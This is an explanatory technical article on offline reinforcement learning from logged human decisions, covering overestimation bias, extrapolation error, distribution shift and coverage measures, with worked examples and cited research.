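# Batch reinforcement learning from logged human behaviour

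## Learning a policy from recorded human decisions

Reinforcement learning is the part of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions. A program, usually called an agent, repeatedly observes a situation, acts, and receives a number, the reward, that scores what happened. The aim is to find a rule for acting that collects as much reward as possible over time, and the agent normally does this by trial and error. In offline reinforcement learning (offline RL, or batch reinforcement learning in the older literature), the algorithm must produce a rule using only a fixed set of recorded decisions.

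People often made the recorded decisions. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) give medicine as an example in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*. A half-trained program cannot be allowed to treat patients, but treatment histories already show which tests and drugs physicians chose. A company can likewise record its staff's conversations with customers. Robots can learn by trial and error, but a skill that has to work in many different homes would need a great deal of it, and using old recordings takes less effort.

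Records of human decisions can be used to train a policy that copies the people who made them. Offline RL aims to do better than those people, so its policy must sometimes act differently from them. Judging those actions means estimating what would have happened if someone had chosen otherwise, and the records provide the least evidence about choices that people seldom made.

### The basic terms, through one log

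Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, had people steer robot arms remotely through a set of tasks. In one task, a single experienced operator used the arm 200 times to move a drinks can from a large bin into a smaller one. Each demonstration is a sequence of time steps, each with a state s (where the arm's hand, its fingers and the can are), an action a (the operator's command to the arm), a reward r (1 for completing the task, otherwise 0) and a next state s′. These four items make one transition, and the fixed collection of all transitions is the log.

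A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, written π(a|s). The behaviour policy, μ, is the rule that produced the actions in the log. It consists of the operator's habits, or a mixture of habits if several people contributed, and nobody wrote it down. The learned policy, π, is the one the algorithm trains and that would eventually control the arm.

The return is the sum of rewards from some step onwards, with later rewards counting for less:

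G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with γ = 0.99, where a reward of 1 contributes 0.86 to the return if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17. So an operator who fumbles the can and must grasp it again gets a slightly lower return than one who does not, though both finish the task.

The return from a single demonstration depends partly on luck, so the quantity of interest is the average return. The Q-function, Q^π(s, a), is the expected return of taking action a in state s and then following policy π. Averaging it over the actions that π would take in s gives the value of the state, V^π(s). The difference Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s) is the action's advantage, which measures how much better the action is than the policy's average in that state.

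Q-values at successive steps constrain each other. The expected return from now equals the expected reward now plus the discounted expected return from the next step, and this is the Bellman equation:

Q^π(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[Q^π(s′, a′)]

Here E denotes an average over the possible next states s′ and the actions a′ that π would take in them. Suppose the gripper hangs over the can and the action is to close it. Four times in five the fingers catch the can, which leads to a state worth 0.86. Otherwise the can slips to a position worth 0.50. Closing the gripper brings no immediate reward, so its Q-value is 0.99 × (0.8 × 0.86 + 0.2 × 0.50), or about 0.78. This calculation relies on the Markov assumption, which is that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. A problem that satisfies this assumption is a Markov decision process.

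For the best possible policy the average over a′ becomes a maximum:

Q*(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[max over a′ of Q*(s′, a′)]

An agent that knew Q* could act optimally by picking the highest-valued action in every state. In practice, the probabilities needed to compute the expectation E are unknown, so algorithms use recorded transitions instead. Q-learning, the standard method, takes a transition (s, a, r, s′) and moves its current estimate of Q(s, a) towards the target r + γ max Q(s′, a′). The target also contains an estimate, and training one estimate towards another is called bootstrapping.

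The reward and the next state s′ in that target come from the log, but a′ is the action with the highest current estimate in s′, and operators may never have taken that action in that state. Picking the highest of several noisy estimates introduces an upward error called overestimation bias.

### Fitted Q-iteration and the names of the field

In *Tree-Based Batch Mode Reinforcement Learning* (2005), Ernst, Geurts and Wehenkel stated the problem much as it is stated today, as computing a policy as close as possible to the optimal one from only a set of transitions. Their algorithm, which they had described in an earlier paper but named fitted Q-iteration in this one, solves a series of ordinary regression problems. It starts with a Q-function equal to zero everywhere, so the first pass fits a model that predicts the recorded reward from the state and action, which is planning one step ahead.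 The second pass keeps the same inputs but replaces each output with r + γ max Q(s′, a′), using the model from the first pass. Each further pass extends the planning horizon by one step, and the final policy picks the action with the highest fitted value. Gordon had already proposed fitted value iteration, and Ormoneit and Sen had applied the idea to kernel regression in 2002. Ernst and colleagues allowed any regression method and tested the algorithm with ensembles of decision trees.

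Ernst and colleagues also showed that the loss from stopping after N passes is at most 2γ^N·B/(1 − γ)², where B is the largest possible size of a reward. This bound shrinks geometrically with N, but it applies to the exact Q-functions. They point out that using it to choose N assumes the fitted functions are close to the exact ones. Whether they are close depends on the log, and the paper made no particular assumptions about the log. The transitions could come from one long episode or many short ones, and from any source.

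"Batch" became an awkward name once neural networks came into use, because networks are also trained in batches, small samples that the algorithm draws one after another. In a 2012 survey, Lange and colleagues tried to clarify the term by using "pure" batch learning for a fixed log and "growing" batch learning for a log that the agent keeps adding to. Levine and colleagues preferred "offline" for the fixed case.

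### Why off-policy algorithms still need fresh data

An on-policy algorithm learns only from actions that its current policy has just taken. An off-policy algorithm can also use actions from other policies, including, as Murphy notes, human demonstrations. Q-learning is off-policy because its target can be computed without knowing who took the recorded action or why. Offline learning is the extreme case, in which all the data come from other policies and no more will be collected. In principle, an off-policy algorithm is easy to run offline. Levine and colleagues describe loading the log into the algorithm's memory of past transitions, known as a replay buffer, and setting the number of new steps it collects per round to zero.

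Off-policy algorithms often fail when trained only on recorded human decisions, and the reason lies in how people normally run them. The agent acts, stores the transition, trains on the stored data, then acts again with the updated policy. It explores little, typically by mixing a small share of random actions with the ones it currently rates highest. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, observed that the stored data therefore stay closely related to the current policy, which makes these algorithms nearly on-policy in practice.

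They tested what happens without that relation on a simulated hopping robot, using DDPG, a widely used off-policy algorithm for continuous actions. One agent collected data in the usual way, and a second trained on the data without ever acting. In the first setting, the second agent received everything the first had gathered over a million steps with a lot of random variation in its actions. In the next, both agents trained at the same time on the same growing store of data. In the last, the data were a million transitions from an already trained expert. In all three, the second agent did significantly worse than the one that had supplied the data. With expert data, it soon drifted to actions the expert would not have taken, and its value estimates diverged.

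The side-by-side result is the most informative because both agents had the same algorithm and the same data. Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, repeated the comparison on 57 Atari games, with an active agent that played and a passive one that received the same training batches in the same order. The passive agent generally failed to learn adequately from data that was sufficient for the active one. After 100 million steps, the two preferred different actions in more than three quarters of the states, on average. In a harsher version, the passive agent began as an exact copy of a trained active agent. The active agent then stopped learning and only played to supply data, and the copy's performance declined quickly in all but the easiest games.

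The passive agent cannot correct its estimates by acting on them. If an acting agent overrates an action, it will take that action, get a worse result than expected and lower the estimate. An offline algorithm that makes the same mistake never gets that result, so the error stays and can spread to other estimates through bootstrapping. Fresh data had been correcting these errors, which is why the standard algorithms looked more robust than they were. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) tested existing algorithms on several Atari games with data from a single behaviour policy, and found that they did worse than both an ordinary agent that could play and the policy that had produced the data.

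### Copying and reweighting

Behaviour cloning is an easy way to approximate the behaviour policy. It trains a model by supervised learning to predict the logged action from the state, then takes the predicted action. It ignores rewards and doesn't use a Q-function, so overestimated action values can't affect its choices. However, it copies the operators' mistakes along with their skill. Any offline RL method for human logs has to improve on this baseline enough to justify its added complexity, which can be hard when the operators are good.

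Many methods also need a measure of how far the learned policy departs from the people's. The simplest is the importance ratio, the probability of a logged action under the learned policy divided by its probability under the behaviour policy:

π(a|s) / μ(a|s)

If the operators took an action 10 per cent of the time in a given state and the learned policy would take it 50 per cent of the time, the ratio is 5, and each logged instance counts as five. Over a whole trajectory, the ratios multiply. The probabilities of the environment's responses are the same under both policies and cancel, so one can compute the product without knowing how the environment works. The calculation does require μ, the operators' policy, which has to be estimated when the logs come from humans. If people never took an action, the denominator is zero and the ratio is undefined.

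### How human logs differ from machine-made ones

Much research on offline RL uses logs produced by trained agents, because these are easy to produce and the researcher controls everything about them. Mandlekar and colleagues created their machine-generated data by training an agent, saving copies of it at intervals and recording 300 attempts from each copy. Such a log mixes good and bad behaviour, but every action came from a program whose inputs are known and whose action probabilities a researcher could in principle look up.

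Human demonstrations are harder to learn from. For a second set of logs, the same researchers recruited six operators (two experienced, two adequate, two inexperienced), who gave 50 demonstrations each. Such operators differ in both skill and approach, so the average of two sensible strategies may be a strategy nobody used. Their actions also depend on more than the current state, including what they did a moment ago, how the attempt has gone so far, and the control device they are using. A model that predicts the action from the current state alone will therefore get the probabilities wrong, however much data it has. *D4RL* (2020), a collection of benchmark datasets for offline RL, lists this dependence among the properties of realistic data, along with partial observability, where the log omits part of the situation. For example, a doctor may react to something about a patient that nobody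 entered in the record.

Human logs can also be narrow. An agent that explores by acting at random 10 per cent of the time, with three actions available, takes each action at least 3 per cent of the time in every state. A competent professional has no reason to explore this way. People rarely try options that look bad to them, so the log contains almost no evidence on whether those options are actually bad.

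Treatment histories contain symptoms, test results and interventions, but not a reward for each decision. Someone applying offline RL assigns the rewards afterwards, for instance by scoring survival, and the people whose decisions were logged may have been pursuing something else. Murphy describes the general hazard that a policy can maximise a badly specified reward and still not do what the user wanted.

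### A log of 1,000 decisions

A small invented log illustrates these problems with numbers. It records a bandit problem, which has one decision and no later steps. People faced the decision 1,000 times, always in the same state, and chose among three actions, A, B and C. A success earned a reward of 1 and a failure 0. Because no step follows, the second term of the Bellman equation disappears, and the Q-value of an action is its probability of success.

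| Action | Times chosen | Successes | True success rate | People's true probability of choosing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 450 | 0.5 | 0.895 |
| B | 95 | 57 | 0.6 | 0.10 |
| C | 5 | 4 | 0.4 | 0.005 |

An algorithm has access only to the two columns of counts, not to the true success rates or the true choice probabilities, which make up the behaviour policy μ. The counts for A and B differ slightly from their expected values of 895 and 100, as is normal in a sample of this size.

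## Why maximising return inflates value estimates

An algorithm that maximises return on the log of 1,000 decisions estimates each action's value by dividing successes by attempts. This gives 0.50 for A, 0.60 for B and 4/5 = 0.80 for C. A greedy policy always takes the action with the highest estimate, so it picks C every time. C's true success rate is 0.40, which is worse than B's and worse than that of the people in the log, whose mix of choices succeeds about 51 per cent of the time.

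Taken alone, the estimate for C is unbiased, meaning it would average 0.40 over many repetitions of the five trials. But with only five trials, its standard error is about 0.22, compared with 0.05 for B and 0.02 for A. An action with a true rate of 0.40 succeeds at least four times in five trials with probability 5 × 0.4⁴ × 0.6 + 0.4⁵, or 0.087.

A real log can hold many rare actions like C. If a log has 20, each with five trials and a true rate of 0.40, each has about a one in eleven chance of showing four or more successes. The chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.913²⁰, or about 84 per cent. If the estimates for A and B equal their true values, the highest of the 22 estimates averages about 0.80, although no action has a true value above 0.60.

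### The maximum of unbiased estimates

The upward error follows from a short argument. Write Q̂(a) for the estimate of action a, and a* for the action that is truly best. In any sample the highest estimate is at least as high as the estimate for a*, because a* is one of the candidates. Averaging over samples gives

E[max over a of Q̂(a)] ≥ E[Q̂(a*)] = max over a of Q(a)

The inequality is strict if another action sometimes has a higher estimated value than a*. Van Hasselt, in *Double Q-learning* (2010), relates this overestimation to the winner's curse in auctions, where the winning bidder tends to have overestimated the item's value.

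Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how large the error can be in Q-learning. They assumed n actions with the same true value, and independent errors spread evenly between −ε and ε. The target then overshoots on average by

γε(n − 1)/(n + 1)

Before discounting, this overestimate is a third of ε for two actions and two thirds of ε for five. It is largest when the actions are equally good, and it disappears when the best action is so far ahead that the errors cannot change which action ranks first. Thrun and Schwartz therefore expected more trouble in robot navigation, where many movements are about equally useful, than in games with few good moves.

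Overestimation does not require the errors to be independent or uniformly distributed. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) considered m actions with the same true value, where the errors in the estimates sum to zero and their mean square is C. The highest estimate must then be too high by at least √(C/(m − 1)). With five actions and a root-mean-square error of 0.2, this lower bound is 0.1.

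In one experiment, polynomials were fitted to noise-free action values at a handful of states. At almost every state, the highest of the ten fitted curves was still above the true value. A more flexible polynomial matched the sampled states perfectly but was less accurate between them. Cleaner records would therefore not remove the overestimation as long as a model has to estimate values between the recorded states.

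### How bootstrapping repeats the error

In the bandit log, an inflated estimate spoils one choice. In a problem with many steps, it also enters the target r + γ max Q(s′, a′) for the state before, whose value then becomes too high and enters the maximum one step earlier still. Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, write this as a recursion. The error after one pass of Q-learning is at most the new error from that pass plus γ times the largest expected error left by the pass before. If every pass adds the same error δ, the bound grows as

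δ + γδ + γ²δ + … → δ/(1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99, the limit is 100δ. If each pass adds a new error of 0.01, the accumulated error can reach about 0.10 after 10 passes and 0.63 after 100. It approaches 1, which is the highest possible return for the robot moving a drinks can.

This is a worst case, since errors of mixed sign would partly cancel, although taking the maximum reduces the cancellation by favouring positive errors. The limit is finite, so value estimates can rise without end only if δ grows during training. This can happen with a neural network, because raising the value of a logged action can also raise the values of similar actions that nobody took, and the next round of targets may include those raised values.

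Van Hasselt used roulette to show how much a small bias can grow through repetition. The player can bet a dollar in 170 ways, nearly all of which lose about 5 cents on average, or stop playing, which is worth $0. Every bet leads back to the same state, so every update target for a bet includes the maximum of the same noisy estimates. After 100,000 rounds, each updating every action, Q-learning with γ = 0.95 valued all the bets at between $22.63 and $22.67. With a learning rate that shrank more slowly, the estimates were around $9.60, still far too high for bets that lose money on average. This overestimation occurred even though no action was rare. Repeatedly taking the maximum of noisy estimates is enough to cause it, and scarce data make the noise larger.

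Van Hasselt and colleagues point out that an error of the same size everywhere would do no harm, because the ranking of actions would stay the same. In practice, the errors differ between states and actions, and bootstrapping spreads the resulting wrong ranking.

Thrun and Schwartz give a case where the ranking reverses. Suppose the only reward is 1 for reaching a goal. True values fall by a factor of γ with each step away from the goal, and the agent follows this slope to reach it. If every maximum along the path is too high by c, the slope can reverse once γ(1 + c) exceeds 1. Five actions with errors of up to 0.15 give c = 0.10, so in this worst case any γ above 0.91 is too high. In their simulated robot task, even the best of six function approximators failed completely once γ reached 0.98. A weaker one often produced values 10 or more above their targets, even though the task's final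 reward was 1.

### Extrapolation error

In offline learning, the largest errors usually occur for unsupported actions, which the log rarely or never contains in states like the current one. Fujimoto and colleagues named the resulting error in the value estimates extrapolation error. It arises when the policy being evaluated selects an unfamiliar action a′ in the next state s′, so the target includes a value for which the log offers little or no evidence. They attribute this error to three related causes: absent data, model bias and training mismatch.

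Missing data is the most obvious source of error in value estimates. If no operator ever opened the gripper halfway through lifting the can, the estimated value of doing so depends entirely on how the network generalises from other actions, and may be arbitrarily wrong.

Model bias comes from small samples. The "model" here is the environment as the log implies it, and the bias exists even if the algorithm never builds an explicit model. In the earlier example, closing the gripper catches the can four times in five and is worth about 0.78. Suppose the log contains five such attempts from a certain position, and all five succeeded. Q-learning then treats success as certain and estimates the value at 0.99 × 0.86, or about 0.85.

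Training mismatch can occur even with enough data. The algorithm samples transitions uniformly from the log, so the network is most accurate for the actions people took most often. In the bandit log, A contributes 900 of the 1,000 terms in the training loss and C contributes five. If the network can't fit both well, it will be less accurate on C, whose estimate matters most if the learned policy always chooses C. Giving rare transitions more weight can help, but only if the log contains them.

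None of these causes necessarily pushes value estimates upwards. The estimate for an unseen action can just as easily be too low, but a policy that maximises value will avoid that action and select ones whose values are overestimated. Collecting more records of the same people should reduce model bias, but it does little to correct the estimates for actions those people never take.

### Diverging values on Hopper and HalfCheetah

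The clearest demonstrations come from simulated robots with continuous actions, such as the force on each joint. An algorithm cannot list every possible force and take the maximum, so it trains two networks. The critic estimates the Q-function, and the actor learns to output actions with high estimated values. The actor will therefore also learn to output actions whose values the critic overestimates.

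In the hopping-robot experiments with DDPG, Fujimoto and colleagues compared the critic's estimates with the returns that the policy earned. When two agents trained side by side on the same data, the acting agent's estimates were highly stable, while those of the agent that never acted diverged. They suggest that the differences between the two initial policies were enough to cause the non-acting agent's poor results. The estimates were still highly unstable on a more varied log, which they had collected with the noise setting at 0.5 instead of the usual 0.1 to cover more states and actions. On expert data, the agent's drift and its diverging values both began with the critic overrating actions that the expert had not tried.

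Kumar and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained another standard algorithm, soft actor-critic, on an expert's data from HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. The resulting policy earned negative returns while its Q-values were large and positive. Performance also deteriorated as training went on, which looks like ordinary overfitting, a problem usually treated with more data.

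Increasing the expert data from 10,000 to 100,000 samples did not help in *Data-driven deep reinforcement learning* (Kumar, 2019), where no run succeeded at either size. The value estimates diverged in some runs and converged to wrong numbers in others. The larger dataset probably didn't help because it added more expert actions but hardly any of the actions towards which the actor was drifting.

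Errors in the values of unsupported actions can spread, so even a decision that people made hundreds of times can end up with a badly wrong value. Kumar and colleagues mapped the errors after each round of Q-learning in a small grid world. The goal was at the bottom left, but the behaviour policy mostly headed for the bottom-right corner, with a little random exploration. Large errors began in the part of the grid with little data and spread through the targets into the part with plenty.

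### How much bootstrapping is to blame

Kumar and colleagues treat bootstrapping from unsupported actions as a key source of the failure. Ostrovski and colleagues tested this in their Atari comparison of active and passive agents. They computed the passive agent's targets with the active agent's networks, so both learned from the same sequence of targets. The passive agent then no longer overestimated values relative to the active one, but its performance barely improved.

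Ostrovski and colleagues also took the passive agent that started as an exact copy of a trained one and replaced its Q-learning with ordinary regression on the returns in its data, which uses no bootstrapping and no maximum during training. Its predictions were accurate for the usual actions but poor for unusual ones, and occasionally too high. A policy that acted greedily on these predictions collapsed as badly as it had with Q-learning. Strong and growing overestimation appeared in only about 12 of the 57 games, although the passive agent failed across the games generally. They conclude that bootstrapping amplifies the failure but does not cause it.

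The bandit log supports them, because it involves no bootstrapping and one maximum at the end is still enough to select C. An offline method that stops errors from spreading during training therefore still has to prevent the final policy from choosing the most overestimated action. The amplification still matters, since diverging values on Hopper and HalfCheetah are hard to explain without it.

### What fresh data would correct

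Suppose an agent could act on its estimates in the bandit problem. It would choose C, and after five more attempts with the typical two successes, C's record would be 6 out of 10, level with B. A few more attempts would put C behind. The mistake would lose the agent about one success compared with choosing B throughout. An offline algorithm can't make new attempts, so C's record stays at 4 out of 5 however many times the algorithm goes over the log.

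Only overestimates correct themselves in this way, because an agent avoids actions it underrates and needs deliberate exploration to discover the error. Online, overrating unfamiliar actions can even be useful, because the agent then tries them and gathers the missing data. Ostrovski and colleagues found that the gap between the passive and active agents shrank substantially when 10 to 20 per cent of the passive agent's training data came from its own play, and disappeared when half did.

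Acting in the environment limits the bias but does not remove it. Van Hasselt and colleagues found that DQN, the standard deep version of Q-learning, consistently overestimated its own returns on six Atari games while playing them. In two of the games the overestimates became extreme, and scores dropped when the overestimation began. Researchers had therefore been working on remedies well before offline RL became popular.

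### What double critics and target networks leave unsolved

Double Q-learning, van Hasselt's remedy, trains two Q-functions on separate experience. One selects the best action in the next state and the other estimates its value. Unusually high rewards in one half of the data don't inflate the estimate, because the action is selected using one half and valued using the other. The estimate can now be too low, because the selected action may not be the best one. In the roulette game, the method converged much faster towards sensible values.

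Five trials give double estimation little data to split. C failed only once, so splitting its record into two trials and three always leaves one part with a perfect score. Choosing an action using that part means choosing C. The other part then gives C an estimated value of 0.50 or 0.67, which is closer to the true value than 0.80 but still too high. The errors of double estimation average out over many possible logs, but an offline algorithm has only one log to learn from.

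Target networks address a different problem, which is that each error in the Q-network can feed straight back into its next target. A target network is a copy of the Q-network that the algorithm holds fixed or updates slowly, and it supplies the targets for training the main network. *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger, 2018) shows that a stable target slows the accumulation of error. But a target network adds no information about actions missing from the log, so a wrong value for one of them will still reach the other estimates, only later.

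Double DQN, the deep-network version of double Q-learning, uses the existing target network as the second Q-function instead of training another. Van Hasselt and colleagues obtained more accurate values and higher Atari scores with it. In actor-critic methods, though, the policy changes slowly, and Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger found the current and target networks too similar for this to help much. Their algorithm, TD3, trains two critics and uses the lower value in the target. This can underestimate values, which they consider far preferable to overestimating them, because the policy avoids underrated actions and so does not spread the error.

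A robotics experiment is consistent with that preference. In *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), robot arms learn online while a person intervenes when needed. Across five tasks, the baseline critic's estimates were 0.019 to 0.114 above the observed returns on poorly executed stretches of episodes that eventually succeeded. The paper's method lowered the estimates to 0.042 to 0.152 below those returns, and average success rose from 58.0 to 82.5 per cent. The method also trained the actor directly on the human's corrections, so the lower estimates can explain only part of the improvement.

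Taking the lower of two critics' value estimates reduces overestimation only where the critics disagree. TD3's critics are not fully independent, as Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger acknowledge, because they share the same stored data and targets. Offline, both must extrapolate from the same log, so they can easily overrate the same unsupported action. The passive Atari agents failed even though they used Double DQN with a target network.

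### The size of the bias in 2026

Zhang, Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, measured the gap between estimated values and actual discounted returns for three offline methods. TD3+BC is TD3 plus a penalty for departing from the logged actions. CQL lowers the values of actions outside the log. TD3PA, their own method, computes its targets with actions shifted towards those on which two critics agree. They measured the actual returns by running each policy from 1,000 randomly selected states. The table pairs some of the gaps with the scores they report, where 100 is expert performance.

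| Task and log | TD3+BC: gap (score) | CQL: gap (score) | TD3PA: gap (score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, mediocre policy | 132.85 (48.3) | 36.24 (47.0) | 17.45 (46.4) |
| HalfCheetah, mediocre and expert | 341.42 (90.7) | 32.76 (90.7) | 16.43 (92.1) |
| Ant robot, small maze | 86.42 (78.6) | 54.59 (74.0) | 54.23 (95.0) |
| Ant robot, large maze | 110.89 (0.2) | 65.79 (15.8) | 64.32 (65.2) |

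Reward scales differ between tasks, so the gaps are comparable only within a row. Zhang and colleagues interpret them as overestimation, although a method that deliberately lowers values, like CQL, could also underestimate them. Large errors persist even in TD3+BC, which has two critics, target networks and a penalty for choosing actions that differ from those in the data.

This gap alone is not a reliable way to judge a policy. On the first HalfCheetah log, TD3+BC has more than seven times the gap of TD3PA but a slightly higher score. In the large maze, CQL and TD3PA have almost the same gap, but TD3PA scores four times as high. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* found that the strongest performers on Atari also had stable value estimates, so performance and value estimates are somewhat related. But the gap is an average over states, so it cannot show whether the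 errors change which action has the highest estimated value. Measuring the gap also required running the policies, which someone with only a log of human decisions cannot do.

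## Distribution shift and data coverage

A learned policy can depart from a log in the actions it takes or the states it reaches. Suppose that in every demonstration of the drinks-can task the operator grips the can from above, but the learned policy grips it from the side. This is a shift in actions, because the arm is in a position that operators often reached but does something they did not do there. If the can then tips over and rolls into a corner, the arm has to continue from a position that appears in none of the recordings, which is a shift in states. The log of 1,000 decisions allows only a shift in actions, because it has a single state.

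Action shift first causes problems during training, when it introduces extrapolation error into the targets. It then also degrades the deployed policy, which is biased toward actions whose values were overestimated.

State shift mostly harms the policy after deployment, when it can act erratically in unfamiliar states. Levine and colleagues point out that such states do not disturb training, because the usual algorithms evaluate the policy and the Q-function only at states from the log. State shift also makes the value estimate less reliable. Training keeps the Q-function's average error small over the states people visited, but its average error can be much larger over the states the new policy visits.

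Limiting action shift also limits state shift. Suppose that in every state the learned policy's action probabilities stay within a KL divergence (a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another) of ε from the people's. The divergence between the distributions of states they visit is then at most of order ε/(1 − γ)², which is 10,000ε for γ = 0.99. Levine and colleagues call this bound very loose in practice.

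### Small mismatches over a long record

If a policy picks the same action as the human with probability 0.9 at each step, independently of the other steps, it matches a whole 50-step record with probability 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 per cent. In a log of 200 such records it would match about one, which is why estimates that reweight whole records are so noisy. With agreement of 0.99 per step, the probability of matching a whole record rises to 61 per cent.

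A mismatch with the log is not necessarily a mistake. In the log of 1,000 decisions, two choices drawn from the behaviour policy agree 81 per cent of the time (0.895² + 0.10² + 0.005²), so even a policy that copied people's behaviour perfectly would often differ from the next record. The importance of a mismatch depends on how much it worsens the outcome.

In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) worked out how much distribution shift can worsen the performance of a policy trained by behaviour cloning. Ordinary supervised learning assumes that test cases come from the same distribution as training cases. A cloned policy violates this assumption, because its own actions determine which states it faces next.

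Let the task have T steps, each worth between 0 and 1, and let ε be the probability that the cloned policy picks the wrong action at a given step, in a state that the expert reached. The first mistake then falls on step t with probability at most ε. In the worst case it takes the policy somewhere unfamiliar, where it earns nothing for the rest of the task. Adding up the possible losses gives

ε(T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = εT(T + 1)/2

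which is of order T²ε. If ε is only an average over the steps and the mistakes cluster at the start, the loss can reach T²ε itself. With 50 steps and ε = 0.01, the sum is about 13 out of a possible 50. If each mistake cost only its own step, the loss would be 0.5. With ε = 0.1 the sum exceeds 50 and the bound is useless, so *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) states it as the smaller of T and εT².

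The bound assumes that the expert always takes the same action in a given state, since otherwise "the wrong action" has no clear meaning. The error rate must hold on new states drawn from the expert's distribution, not just on the training data. The expert does not have to perform well, because the bound measures loss relative to the expert's own return.

The worst case also depends on mistakes being irreversible. If an expert can tell the learner what to do in the states the learner itself reaches, which is not possible offline, the expected number of mistakes is of order Tε. The loss is then linear in T as long as a single wrong action adds only a bounded loss, such as the few steps needed to pick up a dropped can. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, call this added loss the recoverability parameter.

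Ross and Bagnell found a three-state problem in which the quadratic growth occurs. However, *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (2021) points out that a learner can solve this problem perfectly after one demonstration. Ross and Bagnell's example relates the loss to ε but does not show how many demonstrations a learner needs to make ε small.

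Foster, Block and Misra answered that question more favourably. They studied cloning with the logarithmic loss, which fits a policy by maximising the probability of the recorded actions. With n demonstrations from a deterministic expert, the loss in return is of order

R · log|Π| / n

where R is the largest possible return and |Π| is the number of candidate policies, one of which must be the expert's. The length of the task does not appear. In the drinks-can task R is 1 however long the record is, and with a reward at every step the loss grows linearly with T. The improvement comes from bounding the chance of departing from the expert anywhere in a record, instead of adding up errors step by step. It also needs a policy that applies the same rule at every step, and the quadratic term returns if each step has its own rule. In tests on a simulated walker and an Atari game, longer tasks did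 not increase the loss.

The experts in those tests were trained programs. The old warning still partly applies to logs of human operators, who vary their actions. For such experts, Foster, Block and Misra prove that quadratic growth is unavoidable when rewards arrive at every step, unless something like recoverability holds. The assumption that the candidates include the expert's policy also fails when an operator reacts to something the log omits.

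### Measuring coverage

Behaviour cloning needs accurate predictions only near what people did. Offline RL has to judge other policies as well, so its guarantees depend on how well the log covers them. The standard measure is the concentrability coefficient, which Munos introduced in 2003. Chen and Jiang (2019), in *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, use a simple version of it:

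K = max over π, t, s, a of d_t^π(s, a) / d^μ(s, a)

Here d_t^π(s, a) is the probability that policy π is in state s and takes action a at step t, and d^μ(s, a) is the probability of that pair in the logged data. K is the largest factor by which any policy could make a state-action pair more likely than it is in the log. For the 1,000 decisions, the ratio is about 1.1 for a policy that always chooses A, 10 for one that always chooses B and 200 for one that always chooses C, so K is 200. If people never take some action, K is infinite.

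Chen and Jiang prove that fitted Q-iteration finds a near-optimal policy from a number of transitions proportional to K. By their bound, a log with K = 200 must be 20 times as large as one with K = 10. Their proof also assumes that the set of candidate Q-functions is complete, meaning that one exact Bellman update turns every function in the set into a function in the set. This is stricter than realisability, which only requires the set to contain the true Q*. A larger neural network is not necessarily safer, because adding functions to the set preserves realisability but can break completeness if the update of a new function falls outside the set.

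K takes no account of generalisation between similar states and actions. Xie, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, defined a weaker measure, which Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *OPRIDE*, call the Bellman shift coefficient. For a candidate function f, the Bellman error is the amount by which f violates the Bellman equation for π:

b_f(s, a) = f(s, a) − r(s, a) − γ · E[f(s′, a′)]

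The coefficient compares the average squared error on the policy's own states and actions with the average on the log's, for the worst candidate:

max over f of E_π[b_f²] / E_μ[b_f²]

This coefficient cannot exceed the largest ratio of probabilities for that policy, and it can be far smaller. Suppose every candidate function for the bandit log gives C a value exactly 0.1 below A's, which is the true difference. Any error in C's value then comes with an equal error in A's, and data on A are plentiful, so the coefficient for always choosing C falls from 200 to about 1.1. If every candidate instead wrongly gave A and C the same value, a function could be right about A and B and wrong only about C, and the coefficient would return to 200. A model can therefore make up for missing data only if its assumptions are true, and the log may not contain the data needed to test them.

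### Covering every policy or one good policy

Concentrability requires the log to cover every policy, even terrible ones. *Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration* (2020) illustrates why this is unreasonable with a choice between two options, where people usually take the good one. A good policy should be easy to find, but K is large because some policy always takes the bad option. The problem is much worse in longer tasks. If a policy always picks an action that people choose a tenth of the time, and every sequence of choices leads to a different state, the ratio after five steps is 100,000.

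A much milder requirement is that the log cover one good policy. In the bandit log, that policy always chooses B and has a ratio of 10. According to *Settling the Sample Complexity of Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022), if an algorithm lowers its value estimates where data are thin, it is enough for the log to cover the states and actions that the target policy can reach. Plain maximisation has no such guarantee. In the bandit example, the greedy policy chooses C even though the log covers B well.

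The weaker requirement also gives a weaker guarantee. Xie and colleagues guarantee a return close to that of any policy the log covers, which may be well below the best possible return. *A Tutorial* (2025), an introduction to the theory, lowers the goal from approximating the optimal policy to doing about as well as the behaviour policy, which is always covered by its own log.

### Two lower bounds

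In supervised learning, if the right answer is a linear function of d known features and the data vary along all of them, the number of examples needed grows only polynomially with d. Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020) showed in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?* that this does not carry over to offline RL. Even if the Q-function of every policy is exactly linear in the features and the log covers the features as evenly as is mathematically possible, any algorithm may need on the order of (d/2)^T transitions, where T is the horizon, to estimate a policy's value with useful accuracy.

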